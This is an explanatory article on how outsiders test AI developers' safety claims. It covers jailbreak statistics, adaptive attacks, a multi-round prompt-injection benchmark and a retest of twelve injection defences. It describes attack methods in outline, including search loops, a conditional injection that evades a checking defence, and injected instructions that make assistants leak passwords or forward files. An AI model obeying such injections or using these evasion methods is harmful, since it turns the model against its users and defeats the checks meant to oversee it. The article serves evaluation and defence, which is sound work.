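# Independent Tests of AI Developers' Safety Claims

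## What developers claim about safety and how outsiders can check it

Developers of large AI models regularly publish safety claims, which are statements that a defence, a watermark or a training method achieves a stated safety result. A developer may claim, for example, that a filter keeps weapons information away from users, that an invisible mark in generated text survives editing, or that a new training method has made a model more honest. The developer normally designs and runs the test behind the claim and decides which figures to publish. Outsiders then try to check whether the result holds. Some of them work under contract to the developer, some work for governments or universities, and some are hobbyists with an ordinary account.

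On 3 February 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a typical safety claim about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer built it to refuse. For example, if a library's chatbot is trained never to reveal how a detective novel ends, a reader who gets it to name the murderer by asking for a bedtime story has jailbroken it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected version of Claude and 4.4% of the time when classifiers guarded it. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. The library could add one that blocks any reply containing the murderer's name.

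### What stands behind 86% and 4.4%

Both figures are for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4% was measured with one classifier screening the user's input and another screening the model's output. The technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that both were trained to recognise only chemical-weapons content. The same announcement reported a separate test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the system fail. None of them found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. However, they attacked an earlier prototype, which guarded an older version of Claude and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The red-teaming result and the low refusal figures therefore come from different systems.

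The 4.4% figure comes from a test that used a list of prompts fixed in advance. Anthropic says there were 10,000 machine-generated prompts, while Sharma and colleagues describe a held-out set of 5,681, made with techniques that they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. They designed some of these prompts specifically to get past classifiers, but the prompts did not change in response to refusals, as a person's would.

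The 86% baseline depends on the list of prompts as well as the model. Sharma and colleagues had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse, so the list was rich in attacks that work. When they ran a sample of their human red-teamers' prompts against an unguarded Claude, with a different bar for success, only about 14% succeeded. Even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16%. The researchers suspect that the red-teamers changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the classifiers.

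Attackers also differ in what they can see. A black-box attacker can only send the model questions and read its outputs. A white-box attacker can also see the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and its internal states, and can watch how those states change just before the model refuses a request. Testers who work with a developer often get a level of access between these two. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave some outside evaluators versions with the safety filters off, and that the longest continuous access before release lasted between two and three weeks.

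The effort needed to break a model's safeguards also matters, and testers measure it in time or money. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies reported that the same model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, gives estimates in dollars. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost an estimated $58. The testers found no such attack for the two strongest models and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

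An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets for which at least one attempt succeeds, and published studies often leave unclear which they report. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 20 novels and the library chatbot gives away an ending 30 times. The rate is 15% of attempts, but if those 30 successes fall on 15 different novels, it is also 75% of targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two rates can differ. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A question that works on 1% of attempts therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Anthropic's figures are shares of attempts, and a rate of 4.4% on a list of 5,681 prompts means that about 250 of them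 work.

The remaining jailbreaks are less alarming if each works on only one question. For dangerous subjects, the greater worry is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues found no single technique in their set that got answers to all ten questions. But tests define "universal" differently. Anthropic's prototype test required detailed answers to all ten questions, and its public challenge in February 2025 required answers to all eight, which one entrant achieved. FAR.AI counts a strategy as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A developer can therefore more easily report that nobody found a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's rule than under FAR.AI's.

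Test results also depend on the grader, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic used language models as graders and counted an attack as successful if the answer was not a refusal, addressed the original question, covered at least 25% of the topics in the helpful-only model's answers and touched at least two distinct harmful topics. Such graders make mistakes, which a high overall accuracy can hide. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A grader that judges 80% of the answers from each correctly can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it errs towards "harmful" on one system's answers and towards "harmless" on the other's. Franco (2026), who tested two Claude models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had a panel of three models recheck every apparent success.

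A classifier that blocked everything would reduce the jailbreak success rate to zero, so a safety claim should also include how much the classifier increases refusals and computation. Anthropic reported 23.7% more computation and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, varied between question sets. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, against 1.5% of an easier set. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible on their own jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms under fixed caps. Different caps would have changed both the 4.4% jailbreak success rate and the 0.38-point rise in refusals. UK AISI advises developers to start by stating the requirements a safeguard must meet,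 because without them a reader cannot tell whether 4.4% is good enough.

### Prompt injection and watermarks

Claims about other defences have the same parts, though the attacker has a different goal. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user attempts, a prompt injection is an attack on the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. For example, a reader might ask the library chatbot to summarise a page of reviews that contains an instruction, in invisible text, to recommend one publisher's books.

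A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer's software adds to generated text, images or sound so that a detector can recognise the content later. Watermark removal means altering the content until the detector no longer recognises it. For example, a student might reword a watermarked essay sentence by sentence. Watermark spoofing means putting a developer's watermark on content that the developer's model did not produce. If someone put a company's watermark on their own holiday photograph, the detector would attribute the picture to the company's model. A watermark should not spoil the content, and a removal attack is of little use if it leaves the essay too poor to hand in.

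### Who does the checking

"Independent" testing covers quite different arrangements. The table gives the usual pattern for each.

| Tester | Who chooses the target | Who pays | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited and paid testers | The developer offers a model and a risk area; testers choose their methods | The developer, in fees or free use of the model | The developer reviews the text and can withhold approval |
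| Government institutes working with the developer | Institute and developer together | Taxpayers | The institute for its own papers, the developer for its model documentation |
| Competitors | The competitor | The competitor | The competitor |
| Academics using public access | The academics, among released models | Universities, grants and charities | The academics |
| Uninvited hobbyists | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, sometimes with a bounty afterwards | The hobbyist, unless bounty rules apply |

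The terms for invited testers are the best documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which never depends on the result, and some decline it. Funding is a problem for testers who want to stay independent of the companies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes the philanthropic funding they have relied on so far as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

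Some testers fit more than one category. Chouldechova and colleagues work at Microsoft and ran their experiments on Llama 2, a Meta model with downloadable weights, so their paper resembles both academic research and a competitor's test. FAR.AI is harder to classify. Its leader, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the group tests unreleased models for many developers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI for red-teaming a later version of Anthropic's classifiers. FAR.AI's public leaderboard later placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the two strongest of four models. Readers weighing that ranking should know of the connection, though it is not evidence of bias.

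Testers can work closely with a developer and still test its models rigorously. UK AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses before release, and Davies said his team had broken every model it had tried. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Three kinds of check

The most familiar check is to attack the defence. A single working universal jailbreak disproves the claim that none exists. If the attackers fail, they have established only that they did not find one with the budget they had. FAR.AI gives the same caveat about the two models that withstood its tests.

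Repeating a published experiment catches other errors. Huang and colleagues had concluded that Llama 2 becomes easier to jailbreak under certain decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Chouldechova and colleagues retested this with the same 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 answers at each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because extra randomness had moved many prompts from almost no chance of success to a small one. The reported effect came largely from combining random settings with many tries. Researchers who propose attacks, as Huang and colleagues did, can overstate their results as easily as those who propose defenses.

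Testers can also test whether a result holds under new conditions, such as another language, a longer conversation or a newer model. Davies's figure of five hours and ten minutes came from changing only the subject of the request.

When a check goes against a developer, the claim may be false, meaning that an outsider reproduces the stated conditions and does not get the stated result. It may instead be narrower than it sounded. Two tests of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, for example, used different standards. Franco covered ten categories of harm, rechecked successes one by one, and concluded that the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". A month later, FAR.AI looked only at fields such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and found no universal jailbreak, which it defined as one strategy that succeeds on most requests. Both can be right,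 but a claim that "Fable 5 resists jailbreaks" would be true only in the narrower sense that FAR.AI tested. A claim can also be true on the day of release and stop being true when somebody invents a better attack.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders need details that testers sometimes withhold. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four at first refused some requests but, within 12 hours of testing each, supplied information that could help plan an attack. Google replied that the tests involved earlier models. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Homeland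 Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions that the GAO used, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The GAO withheld its prompts for fear of helping imitators, and it did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. Outsiders therefore cannot match any of the four failures to a particular company's claim, or tell whether that claim was wrong when the company made it.

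## Why a defence must be tested by attackers who know how it works

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks, like the one behind Anthropic's 4.4%. A real attacker can read about the defence, try something, study the reply and try again. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Defences that did well on static sets have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks, first in image recognition and later in language models.

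### Why the design should not be the secret

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the idea that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design, which security engineers now call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply it to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that developers cannot reasonably expect to keep a defence's method secret, even if attackers never see the model's weights.

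Developers may keep a small secret, like the combination to a safe, if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by sending queries. Generating new random numbers for each input meets both conditions. Adding the same random pattern to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the pattern by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

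Suppose the library from the previous section installs a filter that blocks any reply containing the murderer's name. The filter stops every attack on a list of old jailbreaks, all of which ask for the name. A reader who knows that the filter checks only for the name asks for the murderer's profession instead, and the filter lets the reply through.

A low attack success rate on a static set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attacks were aimed at earlier models and defences, and developers often train new defences on similar examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that the public sets are small, which makes it easy to fit a defence to them. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

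### The history of image classifiers

Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually make one with the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest towards a mistake. They make that change, recalculate and repeat, sometimes thousands of times. The calculation uses the model's weights, so attackers need white-box access.

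Many early defences worked by making the gradient unusable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on missing, random or otherwise unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set on changes to the picture.

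One of the six, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to alter the image. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 47%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

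Another team resized and padded each picture at random as a defence, and called an attack that covered all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a random sample of those choices. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero, from the 32.8% that the team had reported under its own strongest attack.

The same paper lists five signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient method finds none. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs do not cover every case.

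In their 2019 guide to good practice, Carlini and colleagues advise developers who have just finished a defence to take the attacker's role and try as hard as they can to break it. They tested no defences for the guide, so it contains no count of failures.

Developers followed at least part of this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences and got past all of them with well-known tools. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it. The developers of twelve of the defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

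Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so beating all thirteen does not establish a failure rate for the whole field. They also counted a defence as beaten when accuracy fell substantially below the published figure, even if it stayed above zero. However, they found that most of the thirteen gave no more protection than an ordinary model.

New defences for classifiers still fail in this way. Fu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, studied add-on defences that slightly alter a classifier's scores to stop black-box attackers from using them to guide an attack. They showed that adaptive attacks get past even the best existing defence of this type, and proposed a new defence.

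### How an adaptive attack searches

Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the language-model defences they tested. They describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the best, and uses them to update the method for producing the next batch. The attacker can use any of four kinds of search to run this loop.

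| Kind of search | How it produces new prompts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates which changes would most improve the score, then converts the result back into real text | White-box |
| Reinforcement learning | A second language model writes prompts, and training rewards it for those that score well | Black-box, with a score for each attempt |
| Evolutionary search | A language model writes variations on the best prompts so far, and the loop keeps the most successful | Black-box, with a score for each attempt |
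| People | Red-teamers read the replies and think of something new | Black-box; ordinary replies are enough |

Black-box attackers do better if they can also see the probabilities the model assigns to its words or a safeguard classifier's confidence, because they can then tell a near miss from a complete failure. If they see only the model's replies, they have to judge their progress from the text.

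Gradient search is the strongest method on images but is unreliable on text, because words cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as pixel brightness can, and a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise about 20 word fragments. They generally recommend the other three methods.

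Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis. Language models now do some of that work. The test in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts with a prompt injection already on a web page. If the injection fails, a model rewrites it based on the target's response, and the testers reset the simulated environment before the next attempt. But models that write attacks may refuse to pursue some strategies, which is one reason to keep people involved in testing.

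### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repetition alone improves an attacker's chances. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, by the formula in the previous section.

Testers often see every attempt fail and want to know how high the true success rate could still be. If the rate is *p*, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is just under 1%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 random attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. However, a rate of 1% is enough to give a persistent attacker the 63% chance above.

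The bound also covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the 300, so it does not apply to an attacker who chooses each attempt based on the last. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who deliberately searches for it may find it.

### The Adaptive Adversaries benchmark

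*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper on the programme of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each, a language model does a job such as reviewing code or extracting tasks from meeting notes. A second model controls part of what the first reads and tries to make it break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can see all its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender begins each round with no memory of the previous ones.

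Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

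A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost immune. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers had set to save computation. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference site gives a somewhat higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same 0 to 1% after the first.

To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, the researchers ran a smaller comparison on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts per battle. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those that could not won none of 36. A tester with only the second result could have put the success rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, even though attackers that could learn succeeded 36% of the time against the same models.

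Jain and colleagues also saved the prompts from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The prompts worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. Testing a model only with attacks collected from another can therefore badly understate how easily a new attacker would beat it.

The choice of attacker also mattered. Against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 won 3 of 105 battles, while a second copy of Opus won 15. Testers who had used only GPT-5.4 would have reported an attacker win rate of 3% instead of 14%.

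Averages also hid specific weaknesses. Opus revealed another user's password in 9 of 15 battles, while the other two models each did so once. Gemini accepted forged review scores for a conference paper in 8 of 15, and the others never did. The pattern held in larger follow-up tests. The researchers then tried a simple defence on six scenarios by adding a paragraph that told the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 battles. Attacks using forged review scores fell from 13 successes in 45 battles to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 in 45.

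These percentages depend on the set-up and should not be read as rates for real products. The models had no working tools, and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five battles. The attacker also benefited from the defender's lack of memory. In a separate test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. The more useful results are the comparisons between one round and fifteen, and between attackers with and without a record of their attempts.

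### Do unlimited budgets make every defence look worthless?

Every defence seems to fail a standard that puts no limit on the attacker's effort. If someone with enough time always gets through, a developer who makes attacks take a hundred times more effort gets the same verdict as one who did nothing, even though real attackers run out of money or patience.

The image classifiers are a partial answer, because Athalye and colleagues could not show that two of the nine defences they tested were weaker than claimed. Both used adversarial training, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes as robust in practice, though with serious drawbacks. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not protect against other kinds of attack and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Adaptive tests distinguished this limited but real protection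 from defences that added nothing.

Some researchers also object in principle to limiting the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in encryption, but only if that amount is beyond any existing technology, which rules out a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours.

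This argument is strongest when attackers have their own copy of the model and can work undisturbed. On a hosted service, the developer can limit queries and close suspicious accounts, so an attack that needs 256,000 queries is a smaller threat than one that needs ten. The gap between FAR.AI's estimates of $58 for one model and more than $14,000 for two others matters, even if none of the three would withstand an unlimited attacker. The objection is a good reason to report success rates at several budgets, as *AutoPI* (2026) does for prompt injection, but not to go back to static lists, which do not measure cost either.

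Some developers try to stop attacks by enforcing fixed rules outside the model. A separate program checks each action the model proposes. Because the rules do not depend on the model's judgement, even unlimited attempts to persuade the model should gain an attacker little. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that several such systems report nearly eliminating attacks on AgentDojo, a common prompt-injection benchmark. However, an attacker may still find a harmful action that the rules allow, even when a system scores well on a benchmark.

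### A checklist for a credible evaluation

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence can satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not. The list below adapts their advice to language models and adds points from the later tests. It is best used to find faults, because no list can show that an evaluation is sound.

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack outside those limits may be important, but it does not refute the claim.
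2. Tell the attackers how the defence works. If anything stays secret, explain how the developer would replace it after a leak and why attackers could not extract it.
3. Design attacks for this defence, with more than one kind of search, and include people. Do not rely on attacks that the developer used in training.
4. Give the number of attempts behind every success rate and show how the rate changes as the number grows. If it is still rising at the end, the test has not found the limit.
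5. Check that the attack works on an undefended model. Attackers with more access or a larger budget should do at least as well as those with less, and if they do worse, the attack is probably faulty.
6. Combine the attacks target by target. If two attacks each succeed on half the targets, but on different halves, the defence has failed on every target even though each attack scores only 50%.
7. Define success before the test and have people check the grader's decisions, including the apparent failures. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial text can fool model graders too, and checked all their successful attacks by hand. When Jain and colleagues widened their scoring rule to catch forbidden text inside quotations and refusals, the count rose from 108 successes to 152 in the same 945 battles.
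8. Measure over-refusal and lost accuracy on ordinary requests, at the same settings as the attack test. If the developer can adjust the blocking threshold, report attacks stopped and false alarms at several thresholds. Jain and colleagues made a small check of this kind on their added paragraph. A grader rated 22 of 30 answers to ordinary requests helpful without it and 23 with it, though 30 answers are too few to rule out a modest cost.
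9. Release the code and, where it is safe, the model. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as it did testing them.

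## Twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues got past twelve language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They chose recent, well-known defences covering a wide range of techniques, from adding a line to the prompt to retraining the whole model. They tested two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, using the attack they thought most likely to work on each. Like the thirteen image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole field. It also doesn't cover the complete set of safeguards around a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

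### How the defences work

Suppose an assistant built on a language model reads its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the owner's contracts. There are four ways to try to stop this.

Prompting defences change the text around the stranger's message. Spotlighting, from Microsoft, uses markers to separate trusted text from outside material and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the message so the model does not lose track of it. RPO adds a passage to the prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Its developers found the passage by automated search, using earlier attacks as test cases.

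Training defences change the model itself. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use examples of injected instructions to train models to ignore them. Circuit Breakers, from academics and the security firm Gray Swan, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output.

Filtering defences leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard classifier that reads the email before the model does. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public.

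The last group relies on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the email. If the model fails to repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the email, and the system rejects the message. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the owner's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant still tries to forward the contracts, the instruction must have come from the email.

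### Results of the retest

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, in which an assistant uses tools such as email, calendars and Slack. Their automated search used a language model to rewrite the most promising attacks and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The AgentDojo figures in the table are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Fixed attacks" means AgentDojo's standard attack template unless otherwise noted, and "not rerun" means the researchers reported only their own adaptive attacks. The filters were guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro unless another model is named.

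| Defence | Kind | Built by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Microsoft | 1% on Meta SecAlign, 28% on Gemini | 99% on both |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Schulhoff, of LearnPrompting | 4% on Meta SecAlign, 21% on Gemini | 99% on Meta SecAlign, 95% on Gemini |
| RPO | Prompting | Academics | Not rerun | 98% |
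| Circuit Breakers | Training | Academics and Gray Swan | Not rerun | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Academics | Not rerun | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Meta and academics | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | Security company | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | Meta | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | Academics | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | Google | 28% | 90% |
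| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Academics | Near zero (developers' figure) | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Academics | 23% on Llama 3.3 | 76% on Llama 3.3, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures something slightly different, because the attackers had to get past the detector and also make the model do another job, such as sorting spam when the user had asked it to judge the mood of a text. The model did the attackers' job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence, and the detector missed the attack every time.

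MELON, which the academics who built it called a "provable defense" in their paper's title, was easier to beat once the attacker knew its design. It compares the real run, which carries out the owner's task, with a second run, which produces a summary. Without knowing this, the search found some attacks that happened to work only in the real run. Once the researchers described MELON to the model writing the attacks, it quickly found a conditional approach, in which the injected text asks for the harmful action during the owner's task and for harmless behaviour during a summary, so MELON did not detect the attack.

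The often-quoted jump in attack success against Spotlighting, from 1% to over 95%, needs some care because the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%, so testing fixed attacks on Gemini would have been enough to show that Spotlighting added little.

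PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector lowered that rate just as much and stopped fewer attacks. PromptGuard left the rate almost unchanged at 72%, but it stopped very few attacks.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no protection to the undefended model, but their results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. Their search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. They believe a larger search budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. Results also varied considerably between runs, so the apparent benefit of Spotlighting on this model may be partly due to chance.

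### People against automated search

The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 40 challenges, participants wrote text for an AgentDojo assistant to read, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions live, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining an attack after it worked.

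Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario independently while the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer could reasonably conclude that a large crowd finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but not that a typical human attacker is better than the automated search.

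The competition also gives some idea of how much harder each defence makes an attack. On one pair of tasks, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON guarded it. MELON made each attempt far less likely to work on this task, although participants still got past it. Spotlighting had the opposite result on its own pair of tasks, where success against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% of submissions without it to 43.7% with it. Participants may have reused an approach they learned in one challenge in the other. With only one pair of tasks for each defence, these rates are weak evidence about the defences in general.

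The two sets of results are also based on different definitions of success. The competition awarded points only if the assistant both carried out the attacker's instruction and finished its owner's task. The 100% figure includes any attack that achieved the attacker's goal. Under the competition's stricter rule, the success rate for a few combinations of model and defence rounds to zero.

### How much the retest can show

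The percentages in the table are not a ranking of the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so an attack's "success" means harmful answers for Circuit Breakers, a fixed phrase in the output for StruQ, and an unauthorised action for Meta SecAlign. They say the figures are not necessarily comparable.

The researchers also gave their attackers generous help. In attacks on the filters, the search had access to the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually cannot see. The model used for reinforcement-learning attacks had no safety training and had access to the methods section of the paper describing each defence. This help fits the study's aim, which was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take.

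The search was allowed up to 800 queries, but successful attacks usually took far fewer. Among the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 22 with Model Armor and 46 with PIGuard. A limit of 100 queries would still have exposed most of the failures. PIGuard more than tripled the median, but an attacker with a script can easily send 46 queries.

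Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Meta, the company behind two of the failed defences. However, the study also reports that Google's Model Armor failed. Sitawarin, who ran the automated search, had helped to design StruQ, and the study cites Schulhoff, who helped run the competition, as its source for Prompt Sandwiching. More awkwardly, the study left out CaMeL, a defence that five of the researchers, including Carlini and Tramèr, had helped to design.

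Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), who had no part in that study, had already reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%. They presented the work at the NAACL 2025 language-technology conference and released their code, so other researchers can check it. The success rates were lower than in the twelve-defence study, but this may reflect different attacks, models or tasks, and does not mean that these eight defences were stronger.

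### Filters as a first barrier

Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter can be useful even if an expert can get past it. They describe detectors as easy to install and able to block some unsophisticated attacks, but not sufficient on their own.

Their fixed-attack results give a rough test of this reply, since an unskilled attacker is likely to copy a known attack. The standard template succeeded in 30% of scenarios against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard and MELON reduced that to zero, and Protect AI's detector halved it. PromptGuard reduced it only to 26%, and Model Armor only to 28%. The reply is therefore convincing for only some of the filters, at least on this model and template. PIGuard also stops the assistant from completing many ordinary tasks, which a buyer would have to weigh against its protection.

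### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

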